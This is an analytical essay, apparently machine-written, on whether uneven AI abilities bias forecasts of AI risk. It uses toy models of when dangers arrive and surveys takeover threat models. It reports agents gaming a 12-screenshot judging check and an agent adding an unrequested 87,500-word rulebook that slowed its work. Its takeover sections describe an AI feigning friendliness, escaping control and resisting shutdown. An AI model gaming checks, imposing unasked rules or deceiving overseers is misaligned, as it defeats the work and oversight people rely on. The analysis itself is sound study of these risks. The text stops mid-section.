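# Does the uneven ability of AI systems make forecasts of AI risk systematically wrong?

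## Uneven ability, and what it would mean for a forecast to be systematically wrong

AI systems have different strengths and weaknesses from people. A system may solve mathematical problems that specialists could not solve for decades and still mishandle a job that looks no harder than ordinary office work. Researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness". It matters because many forecasters of AI risk start from one thing a system can do, or from a general impression of how good systems are, and infer the whole set of abilities that a danger would require. If abilities do not arrive together, that inference can be wrong, and it may be wrong in the same direction each time.

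Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, gives a detailed example of uneven ability in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026). He asked Claude Fable 5.2, a model Anthropic released that month, to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model produced a website covering all 35 major works on the syllabus, with annotations from Auden's own criticism. Mollick thought this would have taken people months, and he found no major errors in it. But the first version was accurate and dull, the second was a children's game about ringing bells, and the explanations of a poem's rhythm ignored what Auden had written on the subject. Mollick had to point out every fault, and the model then fixed each one in minutes.

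The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) describes another of the tests in *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026). Fable 5.2 directed teams of AI agents that built animated 3D worlds. After 328 worlds of mixed quality, Mollick told it to stop adding new ones and polish the rest. The agents then required each revised world to beat its old version on 12 fixed screenshots, in a blind vote by AI judges. Teams soon repaired only what the 12 screenshots showed. The lead agent banned this, then kept adding a rule for every new problem and deleting none, until a manual that nobody had requested ran to 204 sections and 87,500 words. Output fell from hundreds of worlds a day to around a dozen. In the same round of tests, the model produced a research paper that Mollick, on a first reading, thought was better than he expects of a second-year doctoral student. The paper ran to 182 pages because the model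 responded to each criticism by adding more analysis and cut nothing.

These are one person's trials on tasks he chose. Mollick admits that his vague instruction led to the rulebook, and that he sometimes cannot tell a weakness in the AI from a difference in taste.

### Describing an uneven system

A *capability profile* shows how well a system does on each of a set of abilities, usually with people as the yardstick. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to draw one. If a model scores *x* on a task where people average *μ*, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of *σ*, its entry in the profile is

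*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*.

Their worked example uses an older Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a mathematics competition, it scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human comparison group, which puts it in roughly the top 3%. On a set of visual puzzles, it scored 1.02 standard deviations below, in roughly the bottom 16%. The *peak* of a profile is the level a system reaches on its best abilities, here 1.99. The *floor* is the level it reaches on all of its abilities at least, here −1.02. The two scores average about 0.49, which doesn't describe the model's performance on either task.

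If the human average is put into the formula, every entry is zero, so people as a group are even by construction. Morris and colleagues point out that individuals are uneven, since nobody is equally good at everything. They therefore use groups of people as the baseline and count a model as jagged only where its pattern differs from the human one. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that human competence is itself fitted to the narrow range of tasks that human surroundings and culture happen to present, so "human-level" describes a comparison with a particular population rather than a general property of problem-solving.

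Human ability is still the natural yardstick for risk, because it is what forecasters know and what existing safeguards assume. But using it can tempt forecasters into the *uniform-capability assumption*, the premise that a system strong in one ability, or on average, is about as strong in the others that matter. Among people, someone who can answer graduate physics questions can also see whether two lines on a page cross. Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, describes models that got around half the questions right on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science, but struggled to say whether two drawn lines crossed once or twice. The Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, describes a recent case of reasoning from the uniform-capability assumption. Three years after OpenAI called its models good at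 grade-school mathematics, the company announced that they had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Mukunda attributes the wider hopes of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to projecting that trend forward. The mathematics is real, but whether it is good evidence of abilities outside mathematics is a separate question.

A *threat model* describes how AI could cause serious harm and which abilities that would require. Some threats are *conjunctive*, which means they require several abilities together. For example, a plot might require technical knowledge, skilled laboratory work and months of concealment. Others are *disjunctive*, which means any one of several abilities is enough. For example, a thief might be able to empty a bank account either by finding a flaw in the bank's software or by imitating a customer's voice.

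### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

Roboticists noticed the pattern long before language models existed. Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers perform at adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but hard and perhaps impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive the world and move through it. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, cites this alongside Marvin Minsky's shorter version, "easy things are hard", and lists the opposite belief among the fallacies that have misled AI researchers since the field began. Moravec argued that perception and movement rest on a billion years of evolutionary refinement that people do not notice in themselves, whereas abstract thought is recent and only seems difficult. In a passage of his 1988 book that *On logic and generative AI* (2024) reproduces, he recalls that some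 creators of successful reasoning programs in the early 1970s suspected that robotics had poor results because it attracted less able people, apparently without considering that robotics was the harder problem.

The observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested it. A fair test would sample from all tasks and compare their difficulty for people and for machines. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving those tasks out makes the two kinds of difficulty look negatively correlated, whether or not they are across all tasks. Computer vision was a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines until object recognition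 improved sharply around 2012. The objection also applies to modern talk of jaggedness, since a collection of surprising failures is a selected sample.

With language models, the unevenness appeared within a single system. In 2020 GPT-3 did well on complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. The phrase "jagged technological frontier" dates from 2023, when Mollick and his co-authors used it in an experiment with management consultants, and Andrej Karpathy spread the related phrase "jagged intelligence". Both phrases mean that an AI system can do some tasks but fail at others that people find equally difficult. By April 2025 Mollick was writing of "Jagged AGI" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI across the board). In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he used the term for systems that are superhuman in enough areas to change how people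 work and live, but so unreliable elsewhere that it often takes a human expert to find out where they work. The word "jagged" has since entered official use. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report for it, with counting, spatial reasoning and recovery from errors in long tasks as the weak points.

### Where the unevenness comes from, and whether it will last

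Toner, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces the unevenness to four features of tasks. One is whether anyone can check success. Reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can mark the answer. Planning a child's summer around camps, dates and friends' plans takes no great intellect, but it is hard to turn into a reward signal. Another feature is whether a user can supply the context as text. A codebase is already text, but a colleague of Toner's who manages grant money at Georgetown has to work through several awkward portals and partly outdated guidance and know whom to ask for an exception, and little of that will fit in a prompt.

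It also matters whether anyone is trying to mislead the system. A research group using AI on its own data has no such opponent, but a military user has an adversary with every reason to try. The last factor is physical work. Robots can already mix and measure some new materials without help, but Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts that don't quite fit, works out why, and at one point had a takeout container taped to his apparatus. Toner doubts that an AI without decades of such tinkering could replace the senior scientist who advises him, even if the advice were given over a video call.

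Mollick's examples fit the first of these features fairly well. Votes on 12 screenshots are easy to count, and the agents pursued them hard, but a program cannot judge whether a course on poetry is tedious. If Toner's account is right, a forecaster could predict which abilities will lag, and some of them, such as manual skill or holding up against an opponent, seem necessary for several kinds of serious harm.

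Many people expect the gaps to close. Toner finds this expectation in talk of "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that could do everything a human remote worker does, and in the claim that automated AI research will fix whatever AI is still bad at. The clearest example is a chart in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, which labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. The view has since become more popular. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) summarises a position now common among people who work on AI safety, that within a few years systems will far exceed the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic abilities to learn and that this limits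 their usefulness. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he stands by that criticism but still expects superintelligence by 2030.

Others think AI systems can improve overall while their abilities stay just as uneven. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, with gaps between them that the model has to guess across. If short gaps of 2 metres alternate with long ones of 8, the average gap is 5 metres. But a walker spends 80% of the crossing on the long gaps, so the gap the walker experiences averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons shrinks the gaps to 1 and 4 metres, which makes every crossing safer, but the walker still spends 80% of it on the long gaps. This result assumes that new knowledge is added everywhere in proportion, and developers could break that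 assumption by aiming their training at known weaknesses. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, draws on experience of building models and expects something similar. Within a few years, Lambert expects AI to be superhuman at engineering the computing systems that train it, without a dramatic change in what the models are.

The dispute is partly about the end state, but forecasts of danger are mostly about when things happen along the way. Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, and asks instead in what order abilities will arrive and how far apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a compatible point about definitions. If AGI means expert level on *all* tasks, the term remains coherent however unevenly abilities develop, because AGI has not arrived until AI meets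 that standard. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that even the first system to match the median human on most cognitive tasks, a lower bar, will already be superhuman on many of them. A danger that requires high ability at only a few tasks could precede that milestone by years.

### Three hypotheses about the errors

Any forecast of a new technology is likely to be wrong. The error is a *systematic error* if its direction was predictable in advance, and scatter if forecasts turn out too early or too late without a pattern. Three hypotheses about forecasts of AI risk should be kept separate, because each would require a different correction.

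The **speed hypothesis** holds that forecasters misjudge the overall pace of AI progress and that uneven ability doesn't explain their errors. If so, forecasts about mathematics, computer break-ins and laboratory work should all be too late or all be too early, with errors of roughly the same size. Forecasts of dangers with one requirement should be about as wrong as forecasts of dangers with six. A single correction, such as halving every predicted waiting time, would fix most of the errors.

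Under the **scatter hypothesis**, errors differ from one ability to another, but not in a way that anyone could have used beforehand. Narayanan's reading of history tends towards this view. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* attributes both alarm about machine reasoning and false comfort about robotics to the same rule of thumb. A record would support the hypothesis if large differences between domains remained after correcting for pace, and neither the number of abilities required nor Toner's four features predicted which forecasts were furthest off.

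The **direction hypothesis** is the most specific. It says that forecasters underrate dangers that need one ability, and so date them too late, and overrate dangers that need many, and so date them too early. This follows if forecasters start from something like a system's average ability, because its strongest ability passes a given threshold before the average does and its weakest passes it afterwards. A danger that depends on one particular ability arrives early only if that ability is a strong one, so the prediction is clearest for disjunctive dangers, where any of several abilities is enough. A forecaster who starts from the most striking result, as in the Navier–Stokes example, should date disjunctive dangers about right and be wrong only about conjunctive ones, which need many abilities.

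Both hypotheses can be true at once, which complicates the test. Suppose a forecaster dates two dangers to 2030, but the disjunctive one arrives in 2026 and the conjunctive one in 2029. Both forecasts were too late, as the speed hypothesis predicts. But a misjudged pace alone does not explain why the disjunctive danger arrived three years before the conjunctive one, an order that the direction hypothesis predicts. The test should therefore remove the error common to both forecasts and compare what remains.

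Few records permit that comparison. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as a forecast of AI milestones and became an audit of the data, after its author found that revised benchmarks did not always keep the same scale, testing procedures changed, and many observations depended on a few sources. An apparent difference between two domains may therefore come from the tests. The gravest conjunctive threats have also not happened, so a forecast that puts one in 2035 cannot yet be judged too early or too late. The evidence has to come from the component abilities, milder harms, and older predictions whose dates have passed.

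## Theory: how unevenness moves the date at which a danger arrives

A small model with illustrative dates shows the arithmetic behind the direction hypothesis. Suppose a danger depends on *n* abilities, and each ability has a date on which AI systems first become good enough at it. The danger becomes possible on the latest of these dates if it requires every ability (a conjunctive danger), and on the earliest if any one ability is enough (a disjunctive danger).

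### Five abilities, each expected in 2030

In a simple example, AI systems gain five abilities on independent dates, each following a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 2030 and a standard deviation of 3 years. Each ability has about a two-thirds chance of arriving between 2027 and 2033, and the early arrival of one does not make the others more likely to arrive early. A forecaster who thinks about a typical ability would date any danger built from these five to 2030.

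By 2030 each ability has an even chance of having arrived, so the chance that all five have arrived is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, and the chance that at least one has is about 97%. The largest of five draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the smallest lies equally far below. With a standard deviation of 3 years, the disjunctive danger, which needs only one ability, should arrive about 3.5 years before 2030, and the conjunctive danger, which needs all five, about 3.5 years after. A forecast of 2030 for either danger would therefore be wrong, even though the forecaster's dates for the individual abilities are right on average.

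| Number of abilities | Expected first date | Expected last date | Chance that at least one has arrived by 2030 | Chance that all have arrived by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2030.0 | 2030.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 2028.3 | 2031.7 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 2027.5 | 2032.5 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 2026.5 | 2033.5 | 97% | 3% |
| 10 | 2025.4 | 2034.6 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Most of the shift comes from the first few abilities. Going from one to five moves the last date by 3.5 years, but going from five to ten adds only about one more year. For a rough forecast, whether a plot requires one ability or several matters much more than whether it requires eight or ten.

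Independence is an extreme assumption, since larger training runs and better chips help with many tasks at once. To relax it, split the uncertainty about each date into a part that all the abilities share and a part of its own:

*Tᵢ* = 2030 + 3 × (√*ρ* · *C* + √(1 − *ρ*) · *Eᵢ*).

Here *C* is the shared part, *Eᵢ* is the part specific to ability *i*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two dates. The shared part averages zero and moves the first and last dates by the same amount, so only the separate parts contribute to the expected shift, which shrinks from 3.5 years to 3.5 × √(1 − *ρ*) years. At a correlation of 0.5, the shift is about 2.5 years, and the chance that all five abilities have arrived by 2030 rises to one in six. At 0.75, the shift is about 1.7 years. With perfect correlation, there is no shift, and both dangers have a 50% chance of having arrived by 2030.

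Because of the square root, even a correlation of 0.75, which most people would call strong, leaves half of the original shift. Correlations between benchmark scores give some idea of how closely real abilities move together, but they are not quite the quantity in the formula, because one model can beat its rivals at everything while its weakest ability is still years from the level that a danger requires.

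The shared part *C* can also represent the speed hypothesis. Suppose progress as a whole runs three years ahead of expectations, and the separate parts are still independent with a standard deviation of 3 years. The disjunctive danger then arrives 6.5 years before the forecast date of 2030, and the conjunctive one only half a year after it. Underestimating the pace and ignoring unevenness both make the forecast for a disjunctive danger too late, so the errors add up. For a conjunctive danger, ignoring unevenness makes the forecast too early, so the two errors nearly cancel and the forecast could turn out about right despite both.

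A forecaster who starts from a striking result makes a larger error. Someone who sees the first of the five abilities arrive and assumes the rest will follow immediately will expect the danger that requires all five about seven years too early if the arrival dates are independent, and about 3.5 years too early if their correlation is 0.75. Misjudging the starting point of progress does not change this gap, because it shifts the first and last arrival dates equally. But the remaining waits halve if every remaining ability starts to improve twice as fast.

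For the same reason, a wide gap in scores can close quickly. Morris and colleagues also calculated a profile for Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to the model in their example. Its score on visual puzzles rose from well below the human average to 0.47 standard deviations above it, while its mathematics score, already high, rose by only 0.3. This shows that a weakness can disappear within one generation of models, though two tests are too few to establish a general pattern.

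### When people supply what is missing

This section has so far assumed that the AI must supply every ability itself, but people who want to cause harm usually have some of what they need already. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares their position to a partly built ladder. A state, a criminal group and a novice each start with different rungs in place, such as money, expertise, materials or access, and AI can add some of the missing ones. The same model may put a harmful outcome within reach of a well-equipped laboratory but leave a novice far short of it.

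Suppose that, in the five-ability model, people supply two particular abilities from the start. The danger then arrives when AI gains the last of the other three, about 2.5 years after the mean date. That is only a year sooner than without their help, because the two abilities people supply are often not the ones AI would gain last. If people can instead supply whichever two would have come last, the danger arrives with the third of the five abilities, and its expected date returns to 2030. A state that can hire for any shortage is closer to this second case than a small group with one trained chemist.

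The calculation leaves out some of the difficulty of filling gaps. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a series of steps and find, in theory and in data, that AI does less of the job when the steps it could do are scattered among steps it can't. People also have to know where the gaps are. In the bridge example from Gans, a walker who can see the pylons can use the short spans and avoid the long ones. Gans shows that learning where the gaps are from experience is slow when tasks differ in many ways. People who can already recognise a bad answer therefore gain the most from AI's help, although they needed it least.

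Whether gaps make a system safer also depends on the kind of danger. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind hypothesize that unevenness lowers one risk and raises another. A very uneven system would be less likely to escape human control than one with even abilities, because it could not carry out a complex plan across several domains without people to bridge its gaps, and their involvement would bring more oversight. But a system that is superhuman at coding or science and has little grasp of context would be more prone to accidents and misuse, because it may pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences. They call this second risk the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend.

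The two hypotheses are compatible. The reassuring one is about a system acting alone, so it doesn't apply when people who want the harm fill the gaps in the system's abilities. The worrying one describes a danger that requires one ability to be present and another to be absent, which the model of first and last dates leaves out. This danger begins when the system becomes powerful and ends when it acquires judgement. If the two dates are independent, with the same standard deviation of 3 years, power comes first half the time, and judgement then follows after about 3.4 years on average. If power and judgement always arrived together, there would be no such period, so someone who assumes uniform capability would overlook this danger rather than get its date wrong.

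Morris and colleagues propose tracking a system's floor as well as its peaks. They argue that complex catastrophic acts seldom depend on one narrow skill, so a rising floor is a warning that a system may soon be able to carry out whole plans. They also expect a higher floor to make new peaks more likely. Both claims are conjectures, and Morris and colleagues call for research to test them. In the model, peaks determine the first date and the floor determines the last, so anyone who watches only the floor will learn of disjunctive dangers too late.

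### Uncertain lists and soft thresholds

The arithmetic works only if somebody knows which abilities a danger requires. Nobody knows this for loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it except at extreme cost. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on which abilities are necessary, what smaller abilities make them up, or how good a system would have to be at each. For instance, researchers disagree about whether a system would need to copy itself. Developers' safety policies set thresholds for one ability at a time, and Stix and colleagues doubt that these can capture several moderate abilities that are dangerous together.

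Some requirements for a danger are not abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a harmful propensity alongside sufficient capabilities, since a system able to undermine control might have no tendency to do so. Access is another requirement. A company can connect a model to its email or cloud accounts at any time, and trends in benchmark scores won't predict when it will.

Leaving a required ability off the list makes the forecast too early, by an amount that depends on when that ability arrives. Adding a forgotten sixth ability of the same kind delays the conjunctive danger by only about 0.3 years, but if the forgotten ability isn't due until 2040, the danger can't arrive until about then. Overlooking another route to the same harm makes the forecast too late. If there are two independent routes that each require three abilities, either route alone would be complete about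 2.5 years after the mean, but the earlier of the two would be complete after about 1.3. With five such routes, the expected date is back at the mean, 2030. A danger that requires several abilities on every route can therefore still arrive no later than a typical ability if there are enough routes.

The level of ability required for a danger to arise can also change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the problem as a gap between AI's consequential capabilities and society's capacity to control it, either of which may grow faster. It notes that control can become inadequate well before AI surpasses people in every cognitive domain, if limited systems operate at sufficient scale or feed into important decisions. This usefully corrects the idea of a fixed threshold, but treating each side as a single quantity hides the unevenness of both. A society can, for example, have excellent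 defences against forged documents but poor ones against cloned voices.

Abilities also become reliable gradually. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models production as a process in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad step spoils a good product. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a system always manages four of them but completes the fifth only one time in ten. A single attempt has a 10% chance of success, but thirty independent attempts have a 96% chance of producing at least one success. An attacker who loses little by failing and can fail unnoticed therefore doesn't have to wait for the weakest ability to become reliable, while an attacker whose plot would collapse at the first visible failure does have to wait.

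### Weakest links in economics

The model also treats a missing ability as fatal, however strong the others are. Economists have a more flexible way of describing how inputs combine, and they have been arguing about it in connection with AI. If *Y₁* to *Yₙ* are the amounts of work done on *n* tasks, a standard formula for total output is

*Y* = (*Y₁*^((*e*−1)/*e*) + … + *Yₙ*^((*e*−1)/*e*))^(*e*/(*e*−1)).

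The elasticity of substitution, *e*, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Take five tasks, each at a level of 1, and raise four of them to a million. If *e* is 2, so that tasks substitute for each other fairly well, output rises from 25 to about 16 million. If *e* is 0.5, output rises from 0.2 to just under 1, and it can never pass 1 while the fifth task stays at its original level. An elasticity below one makes each task a "weak link". A strictly conjunctive danger is the extreme case, with an elasticity of zero.

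In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) add weak links to a model in which machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas. They calibrate it to American data and project two scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth eventually explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks that depended on people. These numbers are preliminary and rest partly on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks were automated in which year. The mechanism is the same as in the five-ability model, but applied to output instead of danger.

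Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a much earlier date. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts this result with Jones and Tonetti's and explains that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation of tasks advances fast enough. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research, which leaves no weak links inside that field, where uneven ability would be expected to cause delay. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the wider disagreement to how much weak links limit growth.

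They may bind less tightly than the name suggests, because people move to whatever work machines can't do. Gans and Goldfarb make this reallocation central to their model. Each task a machine takes over gives workers more time for the remaining ones, so adding up how exposed each task is to AI gives the wrong answer about the job. The effect can be very large. In a model of AI research by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, output when a share *α* of the work is automated cannot exceed

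*L* / (1 − *α*)^(1/(1−*e*)),

where *L* is what the human researchers would produce unaided. If machines do 90% of the work and the elasticity is zero, the ceiling is ten times the human level. At 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, it is about 370 times. Reaching that ceiling would take unlimited computing power, but a danger that requires research to go much faster, and not to run without people, could arrive well before the last ability does. An older review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), found similarly that an economy unable to automate a tenth of its tasks could still see a very large one-time rise in output.

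The results depend heavily on the elasticity, but the evidence for its value is weak. Tadepalli took 0.61 from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. Its documentation says that using one constant number is a considerable simplification and that the real pattern is likely to vary and change over time. There is even less evidence about the elasticity for dangers. No one has estimated, for example, how far skill at deception can make up for poor planning, and the answer probably differs from one danger to another.

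Charles Jones, of Jones and Tonetti, argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links limit the benefits of AI but increase its risks, since a chain only as strong as its weakest link is easy to break. An economy that needs every task done well gains little from an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering, but a malicious user could do great damage with the same AI by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory. This is another disjunctive case, because an attacker needs to break only one of many links. The argument shows well that harm could start in many places, but it is weaker on timing, since breaking a single link may itself take several abilities, and a well-defended link may take many.

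### If AI research brings the other abilities forward

If AI systems become good at AI research, their other abilities could arrive sooner. For example, if this happens in 2028 and progress is four times as fast from then on, an ability that would otherwise have come in 2034 arrives in the middle of 2029. The forecaster who expects everything at once would then be wrong by very little instead of seven years, provided that research was the ability that prompted the forecast. A breakthrough in another field would have no such effect unless it also helped with AI research. However, AI research consists of many tasks, and poor performance on some of them could limit the speedup.

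Tadepalli models this difficulty. In the model, AI research keeps accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of computers only if two conditions hold. First, AI must take over a growing share of research tasks quickly enough that the remaining human work doesn't become the bottleneck. Second, the computing power needed to run AI must fall quickly enough to make up for spreading the same computers over more and more tasks. Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. The first condition held in 85% of draws, the second in 56%, and both in 49%.

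If the two conditions were independent, both would hold in about 48% of draws. The model's figure is slightly higher, at 49%, because the conditions are correlated: both depend on the growth of research effort, which is uncertain. Tadepalli cautions that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are poor and the model leaves out both the computing power needed for experiments and the possibility that AI becomes better than any person at choosing what to study.

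The figure of 85% also depends on a version of the uniform-capability assumption. No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the automated share from the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that systems complete half the time. The inference assumes that a system can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. On the baseline estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. But a real system that can do a week of programming may fail at an hour-long task such as judging which experiment is worth running. If systems still can't do some short tasks however long the horizon grows, the share of work left to people stops shrinking, and the condition that looked the safer of the two eventually fails.

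## What each threat model assumes about the spread of abilities

Tadepalli's model uses one measurement, the length of task that AI systems can complete, to estimate how much of AI research they can take over. Writers who describe AI catastrophes often reason in a similar way. They start from a system's general level, or from one impressive ability, and conclude that the system also has the other abilities a disaster would require. Some argue for this inference, and some build it into a definition. Others don't need it, because the danger they describe depends on a single ability or because people supply the other abilities.

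### Takeover by a general superintelligence

The best-known account of an AI taking control of the world is Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which seems to rule out serious weaknesses. But the chapter on how a takeover might happen doesn't rely on that definition. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, AI agents "might have very different skill profiles", and six "superpowers" would help one of them seize control: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. An ability is a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

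The takeover requires several abilities together. The AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly, escapes human control if it has to, and then acts openly. But Bostrom doesn't assume that the superpowers arrive together. An AI that is strong at AI research could build the social skills it lacks, and in the scenario it may gain every superpower it didn't start with while improving itself. The argument therefore depends less on the AI's abilities being even than on *conversion*, how quickly an AI can use one ability to obtain the others.

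Commenters on *Superintelligence 8* suggested more ways an AI could turn one ability into others. An AI with superhuman social skills could persuade human researchers to improve it, and one that was good at hacking or business could pay them. Another commenter imagined an AI that only traded shares and came to own a large part of the world's wealth. Someone replied that the world would permanently close its stock markets before allowing that. Both points seem right. An AI can use one strong ability to gain others, but this takes time and gives everyone else a chance to react. Bostrom also suggests that a few narrow strengths could be enough to take over much of the accessible universe, but he is describing a patient agent with no opponents.

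Some critics trace the problem to the word "intelligence". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three meanings of it in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. One is the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do, and another is a quantity measured along a single dimension. A system could rank high on a single scale and still be unable to do some of the tasks. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* argues more broadly that the concept collapses many abilities into "it's intelligent", although the field's successes had all been narrow. That historical argument is weaker now that one language model can write software, prove theorems and annotate Auden. Bostrom did know that machines' abilities could be uneven. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, which argues against placing AI on a linear scale, quotes him on calculators and chess programs that already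 outperform people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the starker claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that "the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that we lose control", in the words of AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). On the book's website, *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* defines such an AI as one that has the "spark of generality" separating humans from chimpanzees and is "clearly overall better than the smartest individual humans" at solving problems. If "overall better" means better on average, an AI could meet this definition and still be weak at an ability that a takeover would depend on, such as deceiving overseers, gathering resources or surviving attempts at shutdown.

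This threat model assumes that general intelligence will fill the gaps in an AI's abilities. *General intelligence* describes "a central cognitive capability" that lets people learn many kinds of task without a special instinct for each. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a person can look at both and imagine an enormous dam with a honeycomb inside. An AI with this capability would have only temporary weaknesses, because it could learn whatever it lacked. This reasoning fails if AI systems can reach high average scores without the capability, or if human versatility comes from several separate abilities.

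Another page of the website, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, divides intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering towards a chosen outcome. Its examples are the stock market, which predicts share prices better than almost anyone, and the program Stockfish, which steers a chessboard better than any person. Neither can do the other's job. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two skills overlap, since a physicist who wants better predictions has to plan experiments and may discover halfway through that the apparatus needs stronger magnets. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* answers that a weather model able to run experiments would forecast better but still couldn't control the weather. The argument about magnets shows that some steering comes with good prediction, but not that enough comes with it for a takeover.

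Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that "overall better" means good enough at everything that matters. Their argument then doesn't assume uniform capability, and odd failures in current models don't count against it. But it also doesn't give a date. To give one, a forecaster has to estimate when the weakest of the necessary abilities will be sufficient, and rising average scores are a poor guide to that.

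*The bullseye framework* argues that an AGI's weakest ability probably won't be good enough for conquest. It argues that "idiot savant" AIs are likely, noting that Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories didn't harm his chess, and that an AGI would be especially flawed at things nobody built it for, such as conquering the planet. One reply is that developers will build much of what conquest requires anyway, because they have ordinary reasons to train AI in strategic planning, cybersecurity, engineering and running large organisations. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody will try, but it doesn't show that training will work equally well for each ability. Toner's features of tasks suggest it won't, since a company may wait years to learn whether a strategy was sound.

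### Carlsmith's narrower requirement

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion, but not necessarily at every task. Carlsmith calls this advanced capability. The systems must also make plans and carry them out using a model of the world, and they must have strategic awareness, which means that their model represents fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) cites the paper for the view that sufficiently capable AI systems with the wrong goals could threaten humanity's existence.

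Because the definition says "some set of tasks", a very uneven AI could meet it, such as one with superhuman engineering ability and no talent for poetry, diplomacy or visual puzzles. The same system must still have all three properties, so a superhuman mathematician that loses track of a plan after a day doesn't qualify. Later steps of the argument require more abilities, because the system must gain enough power to disempower humanity while people try to correct it. How many more it needs depends on how good the correction is.

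### Whether automated research would even out the profile

Aschenbrenner's chart, which draws a line from preschooler to automated AI researcher, is the clearest example of the uniform-capability assumption. An age label works for schoolchildren because their abilities grow more or less together. The chart labels GPT-4 a "smart high schooler", but GPT-4 could do some tasks that no teenager could and failed at others that any teenager could do. Aschenbrenner is more careful in the accompanying essays. He acknowledges that GPT-4 was uneven, attributes most of its limits to handicaps that developers could remove, and argues that AI needs to automate only AI research to bring about very rapid progress, so robotics and other hard jobs could wait.

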